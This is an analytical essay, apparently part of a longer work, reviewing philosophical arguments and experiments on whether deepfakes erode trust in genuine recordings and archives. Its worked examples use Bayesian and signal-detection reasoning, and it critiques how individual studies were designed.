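Part of their argument is now out of date. In 2022 they pointed out that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skills and a large stock of footage. By 2025 the owners of some Facebook pages were posting pictures of invented Holocaust victims in bulk and earning small sums per post, which makes sense only if the pictures cost almost nothing to make. The page owners had no interest in accuracy, and Meta's content rules did not forbid the images.

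The same checks work better in an archive, where staff and readers both want genuine records and an archivist who knowingly catalogued a fake would risk their career. The argument from animal signals is therefore a better reason to expect a low share of fakes in the archive than to trust the feed.

Their comparison also helps us judge how much doubt should change what people do. Insects may keep visiting flowers even if many are mimics without pollen, because a wasted visit does them little harm. If the mimics are carnivorous, a few may be enough to keep the insects away. Similarly, someone who feels sorry for an invented violinist wastes a moment, but a historian who bases a chapter on him could lose their reputation. A probability of 80.9% may be high enough for the first person and far too low for the historian.

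### Rini on recordings as a check on testimony

Rini is more concerned with how recordings support other kinds of evidence. People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and a recording can expose a lie. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had been involved in the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. People who know they may be recorded also have a reason to speak carefully, even if nobody ever plays the recording. Rini calls this double role the "epistemic backstop" (epistemic means "concerning knowledge").

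Rini thinks recordings can play this role because they give viewers something close to seeing for themselves. Queen Victoria's dog Looty appears in an oil painting of 1861 and a photograph of 1865. People who want to know what Looty looked like must trust the painter's skill and honesty if they use the painting, but with the photograph they can look for themselves. Rini fears that repeated public disputes over alleged deepfakes will reduce recordings to the status of paintings, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". The main danger is then that well-informed people come to distrust all recordings by reflex.

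That reflex would be a mistake even in the feed, by the figures in the worked example. But Rini's most persuasive cases concern recordings that someone has a motive to forge, such as a tape that incriminates a candidate late in an election campaign. Before hearing such a tape, a listener might think it equally likely to be genuine or forged. If forgeries are obvious and the tape sounds authentic, the listener's estimate that it is genuine should rise from 50% to 95%. If forgeries are plausible, it should rise only to 51%. Even ten authentic-sounding tapes, all genuine or all forged, would raise it only to 63%, assuming that each had an independent chance of sounding wrong. A recording could then no longer settle a dispute by itself, as Rini predicts.

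Photoshop did not cause such a collapse, but Rini argues that this is because people could still check a doubtful photograph against video, and they have nothing comparable to check video against. The speed of forgery also matters. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm and remarked that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Hardly anyone could have believed then that someone had forged both so quickly, but AI makes that excuse credible.

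This excuse works less well for historical recordings than for new ones. As Rini notes, Nixon could not plausibly have blamed voice-cloning software in 1974. An archive that can document its custody of a tape since 1974 can rule out a deepfake, although not an older kind of forgery. Historians also already study most of the past without recordings as a backstop. The oldest surviving film dates from 1888, so they check a photograph from the 1860s against letters, registers and other photographs.

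### Habgood-Coote on the practices behind recordings

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings never freed viewers from relying on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintain it, and someone who looks at a news photograph relies on photographers and editors who follow rules and punish colleagues who break them. In Habgood-Coote's view, deepfakes break the rules of a practice that was already imperfect and so make recordings less reliable, whereas Rini believes they turn recordings into a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote also doubts that recordings were ever the foundation Rini describes, since people may check different accounts against one another without treating any as beyond question.

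He supports this with a history of faked photographs. William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" made with multiple exposures. In 1869, after his trial, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on, and feared confusion for "the historian of future times". Two years later Eugène Appert photographed actors re-enacting alleged atrocities of the Paris Commune, pasted the heads of real Communards onto their bodies and sold the montages as prints and postcards. In the 1930s a historian still took them for unaltered photographs of staged events. Film-makers used toy boats to depict naval battles of the Spanish-American War in 1898.

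News photography became more reliable even though faking remained technically possible. Newspaper photographers made truthfulness part of their professional identity, and "faker" became an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that changes in practice did as much as changes in technology to deal with manipulation.

His account helps explain the shares of fakes in the worked example. Fakes are rare in an archive if its staff ask where an item came from before they accept it, and common in a feed if the platform pays for reactions and doesn't ask. The account also fits the result that viewers can learn almost nothing about whether an item is genuine by looking at it once fakes are plausible. But it gives little reason for optimism about social media, where such rules are weak, and the earlier problem of faked photographs lasted for decades. Newspapers were altering photographs by hand in the 1880s,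 and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite scenes in the 1920s. Rini rejects the view that people should never have relied on recordings so heavily, and warns that even those who hold it should expect a difficult transition, because nobody alive in the developed world remembers a time before that reliance. Even if trust rests on social practices, as Habgood-Coote holds, it may take a generation to recover when those practices fail.

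Whether one of Appert's pictures counts as a fake in an archive also depends on how the catalogue describes it. An original print is a genuine product of the 1870s and, if catalogued as propaganda, good evidence about the politics of the time. But it is a plausible fake if the catalogue calls it a photograph of an execution, and it may have been in the collection for decades before anyone had heard of AI.

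### Whether a small risk of error rules out knowledge

Some philosophers hold that even a belief with a 99.9% probability of being true may not count as knowledge, because it must also be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) give the example of Tina, who believes that she is watching her favourite band at a rave where hallucinogens are plentiful. Even if she is right, she doesn't know it, because she could easily have taken a drug and mistaken a cover band for the real one. They argue that beliefs based solely on digital media become unsafe in the same way once fakes are cheap to make and indistinguishable from authentic recordings. A far-fetched possibility, such as an evil demon who deceives everyone's senses, does not make beliefs unsafe.

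*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) extends the argument to rare fakes. Even if nearly all the beliefs people form from videos are true, one sophisticated deepfake that they might easily have watched can make those beliefs unsafe. *Real Fakes* (2022) likewise argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when they leave true beliefs intact. By this reasoning, if one photograph in a thousand in the archive is fake, a reader who opens a genuine one doesn't know that it is genuine, because they could have opened the fake instead.

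If a chance of one in a thousand counts as "easily", this standard is very high, and nobody could learn the time of a train from a timetable with one misprint in a thousand entries. Still, the objection has some force against a reader who relies only on the archive's general record, though much less against one who looks up the individual photograph. If a register from 1946 describes the picture and lists the same number as the back of the print, an AI-made image could hardly have taken its place.

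Diamantis and colleagues similarly want jurors to judge a recording by the facts about its context, with each side free to challenge the other's evidence. They expect jurors to become better at this as they learn not to trust recordings automatically. A court has the advantage that opposing lawyers are paid to ask where a recording came from, while a reader in an archive has to ask without that help or trust that an archivist did so when the item arrived.

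## Measuring what a single deepfake does to trust

People who have seen plausible fakes in a feed have some reason to doubt the next picture there, but they don't necessarily respond as Bayes' rule recommends. Experiments can show how they do respond. Researchers usually show some people a deepfake of a politician and others something else, then ask them questions immediately afterwards. The results help test the second and third links of the argument, which are that people who aren't fooled become unsure and that their doubt spreads to genuine items.

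### Three cuts of a fake Obama video

In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult President Trump. The actor and director Jordan Peele had supplied the voice, and AI software had matched Obama's face to Peele's. BuzzFeed wanted to teach people about deepfakes, so the screen splits halfway through to show Peele speaking. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who study political communication at Loughborough University, made the video deceptive for an experiment by cutting off the second half. When they published the experiment in February 2020, there was no other academic research on the effects of deepfakes.

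Chadwick (2020) explains in *New article* that the researchers placed the video at the end of a survey of 2,005 British adults and randomly assigned each person one of three cuts. The first lasts four seconds and contains only the insult. The second lasts 26 seconds and opens with the fake Obama saying that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything. The third is the full 70-second video, including the part that reveals that it is fake.

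After the video, everyone answered the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Vaccari and Chadwick counted "yes" as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty. They also asked how much people trusted political news on social media, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". Participants had already answered a question about such trust before watching. In the table of results, the "no" column is what remains after the other two answers, and the trust scores seem to run from 0 to 3.

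| Cut | Yes (deceived) | Don't know (uncertain) | No | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 0.711 |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% | 0.707 |

The deceptive cuts did not deceive more people than the full video. The small differences in the "yes" column are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce them. The cuts did leave more people unsure, and this difference is significant. Nearly all of the increase in "don't know" answers corresponds to a decrease in "no" answers.

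The last row is odd because 44% of people who had just watched Peele do the impression still did not answer "no". Vaccari and Chadwick suggest that the word "ever" led some of them to wonder what Obama says in private. If so, part of the measured uncertainty had little to do with the video. That would have raised uncertainty in all three groups alike, so it can't explain the gap between them.

### From uncertainty to trust

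Average trust was about the same in all three groups. Vaccari and Chadwick's conclusion that deepfakes lower trust in news on social media therefore depends on an indirect effect that runs through uncertainty. The calculation treats the two deceptive cuts as one group:

1. A deceptive cut raised the share of uncertain people by 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points.
2. Uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on trust than other people who had seen the same kind of video and had reported the same trust beforehand.
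3. The indirect effect is 0.085 × −0.175, or about −0.015 points.

The indirect effect is statistically significant because its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.026 to −0.007 and so excludes zero. The direct effect, meaning the deceptive cuts' effect on trust by other routes, was 0.005 and not significant.

An indirect effect of −0.015 is very small. If 1,000 people saw a deceptive cut and another 1,000 saw the full video, the first group would contain 85 more uncertain people. If each of them lost 0.175 points of trust, the group would lose about 15 points in total, the same as if 15 people moved down by one answer, for instance from "a little" to "not at all". Judging by the published standard errors, the effect is roughly 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, about 51% of the people who saw the full video would trust social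 media news more than the typical person who saw a deceptive cut, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Adding the direct effect gives an overall difference of −0.010, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.08 points to a rise of about 0.06. A large immediate loss of trust, relative to the full video, is therefore unlikely. Confirming an overall loss of 0.02 s.d. would require nearly 40,000 people in each group, far more than the experiment had.

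### What the comparison leaves open

Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that their experiment had no control group. Every participant saw one of three versions of a deepfake, so they could compare the versions with each other but not with a harmless clip. They could not have detected a drop in trust that was the same for all three versions.

The full video may also have raised trust. Vaccari and Chadwick point out that their result can be read this way, because people who learned how the fake worked were less often unsure. If average trust without any video were 0.700, a deceptive cut might lower it to 0.685 while the full video had no effect, or the full video might raise it to 0.715 while the deceptive cut had no effect. The measured difference would be −0.015 in both cases, but the deepfake would have reduced trust only in the first.

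As with any indirect effect, participants were not randomly assigned to be uncertain. Vaccari and Chadwick adjusted for earlier trust, in case distrustful people were more likely to answer "don't know", and found that earlier trust had almost no relation to uncertainty. Other explanations for the link between uncertainty and low trust remain. For example, someone who found the video baffling or tiresome might tick "don't know" and then, in the same mood, answer "not at all" when asked about trust.

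The lower trust appeared among people who were unsure, which is the most important limit for UNESCO's warning. About half the sample answered "no", and most of them had presumably rejected the insult as fake or out of character. In the analysis they belong to the higher-trust group, along with the smaller number who were deceived. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people who reject a fake lose trust. It supports the narrower claim that a deepfake can leave some people unsure what happened, and that unsure people trust social media news a little less.

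Retellings have often dropped these limits. Vaccari and Chadwick's own popular summary, Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, has a headline about trust in "all news media", although the survey question covered only political news on social media. Chadwick complained in a May 2020 note that the *Washington Post* had changed the summary's headline without asking, and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings". The survey's narrower scope matters because people can distrust social media and still trust an archive.

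Vaccari and Chadwick were also unsure whether lower trust would be a bad thing. They feared that uncertainty might make people cynical, but allowed that it might instead make them healthily sceptical and prompt them to ask where information came from. Answers to their trust question can't distinguish cynicism from this kind of scepticism.

### Finding out that one was fooled

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, used a stronger comparison. Their 951 German participants heard or watched either a deepfake or a real recording, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. The researchers then told the deepfake groups that their recording was fake. Before and after this, they measured how credible people found audio-visual media in general and how confident people were that they could tell real media from fake.

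After the reveal, the credibility of media in general fell in all three formats, but not in the control group, which had encountered a real recording. This is better evidence of spillover than Vaccari and Chadwick's because the drop extended to media in general and was absent in the control group. The published abstract does not report the size of the drop, and two features of the design limit what can be concluded from it.

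The researchers told people in the deepfake groups that they had been fooled. Facebook users often don't find out, since many of the posts that Possin counted carried no sign that they were AI-made. Someone who spots a fake unaided hasn't had the experience that *After Deception* tested, and may feel proud of noticing it. The experiment also had no group that fell for an ordinary hoax, such as an invented quotation in a newspaper article. Perhaps any deception, with or without AI, lowers trust in the medium that carried it.

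Confidence, by contrast, fell even among people who had seen only authentic media, so a deepfake can't have caused their drop. Perhaps answering questions about real and fake media made them think about how hard it is to tell the two apart. Weikmann and colleagues treat the result as a sign of far-reaching harm, but earlier research found that people overestimate their ability to recognise deepfakes, so lower confidence may be more accurate.

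### Deepfakes compared with other fakes

To find out what AI video adds, researchers need to compare it with the same falsehood in another form. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviewed 22 studies, only six of which made this comparison. Two found deepfakes more credible than text, two found no such advantage, and two found that deepfakes were about as likely as text to create false memories.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers made new deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about candidates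 in that year's Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or an openly acted skit. Other participants saw a campaign attack advert or no fake at all.

The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text. It made people think slightly worse of Warren than the audio or text did, but the difference was not significant, and the video was not clearly more damaging than the attack advert. These results suggest that the effect came mostly from the false claim rather than its format.

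In a second task, the same people watched eight news videos and tried to tell the deepfakes from the real clips. Their success varied greatly with what the clip showed, because a deepfake's plausibility depends on the story as well as the picture. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation.

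The results for genuine clips bear more directly on UNESCO's concern. In one clip, Obama, unaware that a microphone was on, hinted to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans believed it was authentic, but only 20% of the Democrats did. For a clip of Trump urging Covid-19 precautions, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was authentic. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that the existence of deepfakes "may discredit real media".

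The word "may" is justified because the researchers had asked people to look for fakes, which can by itself make them reject genuine items. Deepfakes alone also can't explain the difference between the parties, because Republicans and Democrats did the same task. The figures do show that people readily call a genuine recording fake when it embarrasses their own side or flatters the other. Deepfakes give these people a respectable reason to doubt recordings they already wanted to reject.

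### Harm to the person shown

A deepfake can damage the reputation of the person in it even if most viewers don't believe it. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political address or an altered one, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacking immigrants.

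Viewers in both countries found the altered videos much less believable than the genuine ones, but the altered videos still lowered their opinion of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politicians. The effect did not extend to viewers' positions on the issues, since Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week.

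Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, give detailed figures for a similar experiment. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first contained a real clip about Christian values in Europe with an accurate caption. The second used the same clip with a caption that falsely said she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. For the third, the researchers spliced in her words from other interviews. For the fourth, they made a deepfake using a voice imitator and a phone app that matched the lip movements. All scores below are on seven-point scales.

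| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | View of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Spliced clip, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The article gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but all three confidence intervals for that score fit 2.73, so 2.37 is probably a typo. With either figure, the deepfake was the least credible version, and the people who saw it had the lowest opinion of von der Leyen. They rated her integrity 0.30 s.d. lower than people who saw the real post did. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the spliced clip or the false caption, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

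The damage was also limited in scope. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler asked about three broader claims, for example that most EU politicians oppose the admission of Muslim refugees. Belief in these claims did not differ significantly between the groups.

A group can disbelieve a video on average and still think less of the person in it without anyone being irrational. A minority may have believed the video, and even partial belief is a reason to lower a rating. For example, a viewer might rate Pelosi at 6 out of 10 if the video were fake and at 2 if it were real. If the viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is real, the rating should be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2, which is a drop of 0.8 even though the viewer strongly suspects a fake.

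Partial belief may not fully explain why deepfakes influence people. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* tested deepfakes of people confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Most participants relied on the confession when they judged guilt, including some who had read a warning and said they knew the video was fake. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task encouraged this. Someone asked to judge guilt from only a video may assume they are supposed to use it.

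Studies disagree on whether fake video damages reputations more than fake text. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested invented scandals on 2,085 people and found that fake videos, whether made with AI or edited by ordinary means, substantially harmed an innocent politician's reputation, while text alone did not. Barari and colleagues found little difference between video and text. The results may differ partly because Dan's politician was fictitious, whereas Americans already had views about Warren. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that presented invented stories about two real politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, as text, audio or video. It reports that homemade deepfakes can fool voters but may work no better than plain text, which is closer to what Barari and colleagues found.

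These reputational effects are often cited alongside the loss of trust in news, but they are close to the opposite of what UNESCO fears. When a video lowers someone's opinion of Pelosi even though they don't believe it, a false item has had too much influence, whereas the memorials worry that genuine items will have too little. A viewer could make both mistakes, but evidence that fakes influence people doesn't show that people also discount genuine material.

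*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands that compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. It found that viewers considered the plausible version much more credible, but that the implausible one did more damage to the politician's reputation. The memorials, however, are chiefly concerned about plausible fakes.

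### Trust in government and in genuine news

A fake can also lower trust in an institution responsible for what it depicts. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, tested this in June 2023 with 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans. One group in each country saw an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge, set in Detroit or the west of Singapore. The control group saw nothing, a comparison that Vaccari and Chadwick lacked. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

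Americans who had seen the picture averaged 3.48, against 3.19 in the control group, a difference of 0.24 s.d. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, and the picture had no detectable effect. Ahmed and colleagues link the contrast to America's polarised politics and Singapore's high trust in institutions. They may be right, but the evidence that the countries differ is weak. The American result only just reached significance, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large between the effects in the two countries could arise by chance about 8% of the time.

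More importantly, the effect probably came from people who believed the picture. Someone who thinks a bridge in Detroit has collapsed has a reason to distrust the government, and a genuine photograph of a collapse might have had the same effect. The experiment shows that false evidence can lower trust in a government, but it does not show whether false evidence lowers trust in evidence generally.

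Two other experiments come closer to that question because they involved genuine news. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes one by Ahmed, Wang and Bee in which people judged twice whether a news article was real. In between, some saw a deepfake of the public figure concerned, and this changed how they judged the real information. The review doesn't give the size of the change.

Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, examined what happens to reliable news when deepfakes appear on the same platform. People normally find news from reliable sources more credible and share it more. In their online experiment, highly plausible deepfakes weakened this advantage, especially if the platform had labelled the deepfake. This result best fits the UNESCO argument because it concerns plausible fakes and genuine items together. However, the published summary gives no numbers, and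 the advantage may have shrunk because people believed reliable news less or because they believed other news more.

### The shortage of tests with current AI video

Several of these studies appeared in 2025 or 2026 but used much older fakes. Barari and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and Hameleers and colleagues in 2021, and the data in both *Beyond Credibility* and *False failures, real distrust* are from 2023. Hameleers' videos had small visual glitches and slightly unnatural voices. *Beyond Credibility* cites two studies in which viewers found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic video, so the common finding that people see through deepfakes may be out of date.

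Better fakes could reduce or increase the loss of trust. If people no longer notice anything wrong, a single video should deceive more of them and leave fewer unsure, so the immediate loss might shrink. But if they later learn how convincing the video was, they have more reason to doubt everything else, and the drop in trust that *After Deception* found after the reveal might grow.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) shows that researchers can build a test with current tools. The research team used OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney to make videos on everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics, and matched each with a human-made video of a similar scene. After a pilot with 100 people, they kept 21 pairs. They used these to study how well people tell the two kinds apart and how overconfidence relates to their willingness to share. They did not set out to measure trust in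 media.

Utah Valley University's *UVU Study Reveals Concerning Information Regarding AI-Generated Content Prior to Utah Elections* reports no significant difference between deepfakes and real videos in their power to change opinions in a politically representative American sample. The university concludes that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media", but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and both kinds of video might have changed many opinions or hardly any.

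Published experiments may also overstate the effects, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish null results. For this reason, Bumju Jung of the University of Southern California has asked colleagues for unpublished and null findings to include in a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that Jung is preparing with Lynn Miller. But the meta-analysis will compare the credibility of deepfakes and authentic videos, so it won't show how deepfakes affect trust in other media.

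None of the studies above clearly combines current AI video, a group that sees no fake, and a question about trust in genuine media. An experiment could do this with the matched pairs from *Sure Enough to Share?* One group would watch nothing, another would watch the human-made videos, a third would watch the AI videos, and a fourth would watch the AI videos and then learn that they were AI-generated. All four would then rate the same genuine news reports. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, five times the indirect effect that Vaccari and Chadwick found.

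### The studies compared

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccari and Chadwick, 2,005 people | Deceptive cuts of a deepfake with the full video | Trust in news on social media | More uncertainty, but no difference in deception or average trust; indirect effect of −0.015 points |
| Weikmann and colleagues, *After Deception*, 951 people | Deepfake with a real recording, before and after a reveal | Credibility of media in general | Fell only in the deepfake groups; confidence fell in the control group too |
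| Barari and colleagues, 5,724 people | Fake video with fake audio, fake text, an attack advert and no fake | Belief and views of Warren | Video deceived 42%, audio 44% and text 42%; no clear extra harm from video |
| Hameleers and colleagues, as told by Petrova, over 3,000 people | Altered speech with a genuine one | Views of the politician | Fell although viewers doubted the video; mostly recovered within a week |
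| Weikmann and colleagues, *Beyond Credibility*, 802 people | Deepfake with a real clip, a false caption and a spliced clip | Views of von der Leyen | 0.30 s.d. lower than with the real clip |
| *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, 1,187 people | Plausible with implausible deepfakes | Credibility and views of the politician | Plausible ones more credible, implausible ones more damaging |
| *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, 673 people in three experiments | Fake confession with and without a warning | Judgement of guilt | Most relied on the confession even after a warning |
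| Dan, 2,085 people | Fake video with fake text | Views of an innocent politician | Video did harm, text did not |
| PsyPost, Irish experiment | Fake video with fake audio and fake text | False memories and views of politicians | Deepfakes could fool people but may not outdo text |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 613 people | AI picture of a collapsed bridge with no picture | Distrust of government | Rose by 0.24 s.d. in the United States; no effect in Singapore |
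| Miotto and colleagues, online experiment | Deepfakes of differing plausibility | Credibility of genuine news | Plausible deepfakes weakened the advantage of reliable sources |
| Utah Valley University, American sample | Deepfakes with real videos | Change of opinion | No significant difference |

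## Separating the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings and false denials

People can become doubtful without seeing a fake, for instance after reading about deepfakes or hearing a politician call a genuine recording fake. In everyday life, fakes, warnings and false denials tend to occur together, because a widely shared deepfake brings news coverage and perhaps some opportunistic denials. An experiment can vary one of these and hold the others constant.

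A simple experiment to separate these effects has four groups. Half of the participants watch a deepfake and half watch a genuine recording of the same speech. Within each half, some are randomly chosen to also read a warning about deepfakes. Any difference between people who watched the same video with and without the warning is due to the warning. Among people who read no warning, any difference between those who watched the deepfake and those who watched the genuine recording is due to the fake. If the warning improves discernment, it should raise suspicion of the deepfake more than suspicion of the genuine recording.

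### A warning above a genuine video

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, used this design with 1,396 Americans in 2020. They filmed a speech by an actor playing a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment, then made a face-swapped deepfake of it. Half the participants saw a warning above the video that software can now manipulate videos of people to "make them appear to say things they've never said". At the end, everyone rated how strongly they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

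Without the warning, people couldn't tell the deepfake from the genuine video. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points (0.3 s.d.) and of the genuine video by 0.73 points (0.5 s.d.). The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but a helpful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more than of the genuine video.

Participants did not know the fictional politician, so they could not find his words out of character. A second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analysed responses from 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican and so might find the promise odd. For ethical reasons, they did not make a deepfake of him. The same warning raised suspicion of the genuine clip by 0.26 points (0.2 s.d.).

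| Video | Warning | Disagreed that it was fake | Neither | Agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine clip of Romney | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine clip of Romney | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The deceptive cuts in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment mainly left people unsure, but the warning in the Romney experiment reduced the share of undecided people by about 5 percentage points and raised by about 10 points the share who called the genuine clip fake. The warning also affected what people learned from the clip, as the share who answered "true" when asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion was 14.1 points lower in the warned group.

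These effects are at least ten times as large as the indirect effect that Vaccari and Chadwick found, but they mainly concern a single video directly below a warning, not trust in news. Readers could reasonably infer from the warning's position that the video was fake, although the warning did not identify it as fake. The results are therefore weaker evidence that warnings make people distrust other videos.

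Most people learn about deepfakes from the news, perhaps weeks before they see a doubtful video. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a warning may fade in that time, or that repeated coverage may strengthen it. In March 2021 they searched five popular American news sites for articles about deepfakes and got 11,700 results, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". Such coverage continues. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), for example, reported experts' fears that voters would start to doubt what is real. A field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also worked by raising awareness, so it too is evidence about warnings.

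### How doubt can rise while discernment stays the same

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discernment from general doubt. The theory assumes that each picture gives a viewer some impression of fakeness. For genuine pictures and for fakes, these impressions follow two bell curves, each with an s.d. of 1. The viewer calls a picture fake if the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Two numbers describe the viewer:

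- d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of fakes and of genuine pictures. It measures discernment, and a viewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two apart.
- c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. It measures general doubt, and a lower c means that the viewer says "fake" more readily.

Researchers calculate both from H, the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and F, the share of genuine pictures that the viewer calls fake:

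d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a viewer looks at 100 fakes and 100 genuine wartime photographs, and judges 31 of the fakes and 16 of the genuine photographs to be fake. Then d′ is −0.5 − (−1), or 0.5, and c is 0.75. After reading an alarming article, the viewer lowers the cut-off, although the pictures look the same as before. The viewer now judges 60 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine photographs to be fake, so c drops to 0 while d′ stays at 0.5. Useful training might instead double d′ and leave c unchanged. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the feed and the archive from the earlier example, where fakes make up 20% and 0.1% of the pictures.

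| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Genuine called fake | d′ | c | Correct in the feed | Correct in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 31 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| After the alarming article | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| After useful training | 40 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 79.6% | 89.4% |

The alarming article nearly doubles the number of fakes the viewer catches, so it would look like a success in a study that tested only fakes. It would even look better than the training, which raises the number only from 31 to 40. But the article also leads the viewer to mistake more genuine pictures for fakes. Because most pictures in both places are genuine, the viewer becomes less accurate overall, and the loss is greatest in the archive.

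### Explainer videos about generative AI

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues applied this method to 897 Canadian adults in November 2023 (*Echoes of Doubt*, 2025). One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Its example was a false news report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about art, in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The control group watched nothing. Everyone then looked at four genuine and four AI-made news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether each event had occurred.

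The odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher in the disinformation group than in the control group. If the control group called 52% of the items fake, the disinformation group would have called about 56% fake, or one extra "fake" answer for every three or four people. The increase did not differ significantly between genuine and AI-made items. Participants were poor at telling the two apart with or without the video (d′ was 0.14 in the disinformation group and 0.12 in the control group).

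The evidence for more general doubt is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The average c was lower in the disinformation group (−0.22) than in the control group (−0.07), as expected, but the differences between the three groups were not significant. The 16% comes from a separate regression that treated about 7,200 answers as independent, even though each person gave eight. If some people tend to say "fake" to everything, this method makes the result look more certain than it is. Tulin and colleagues also write that people who saw no video already leaned slightly towards "fake", but the confidence interval for the control group's c includes zero.

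The art video, which demonstrated the technology without mentioning deception, is the closest test of UNESCO's suggestion that merely knowing what AI can do may cause disbelief. The art group's odds of saying "fake" were 11% higher than the control group's, but this difference was not significant, and neither was the difference between the art and disinformation groups. The experiment therefore can't establish whether knowledge of the technology or alarm about deception matters more. People who were familiar with generative AI before the study were less likely than others to call items fake. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of UNESCO's suggestion, though they may also have differed from the others in age or education.

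### Whether wording and training can prevent general doubt

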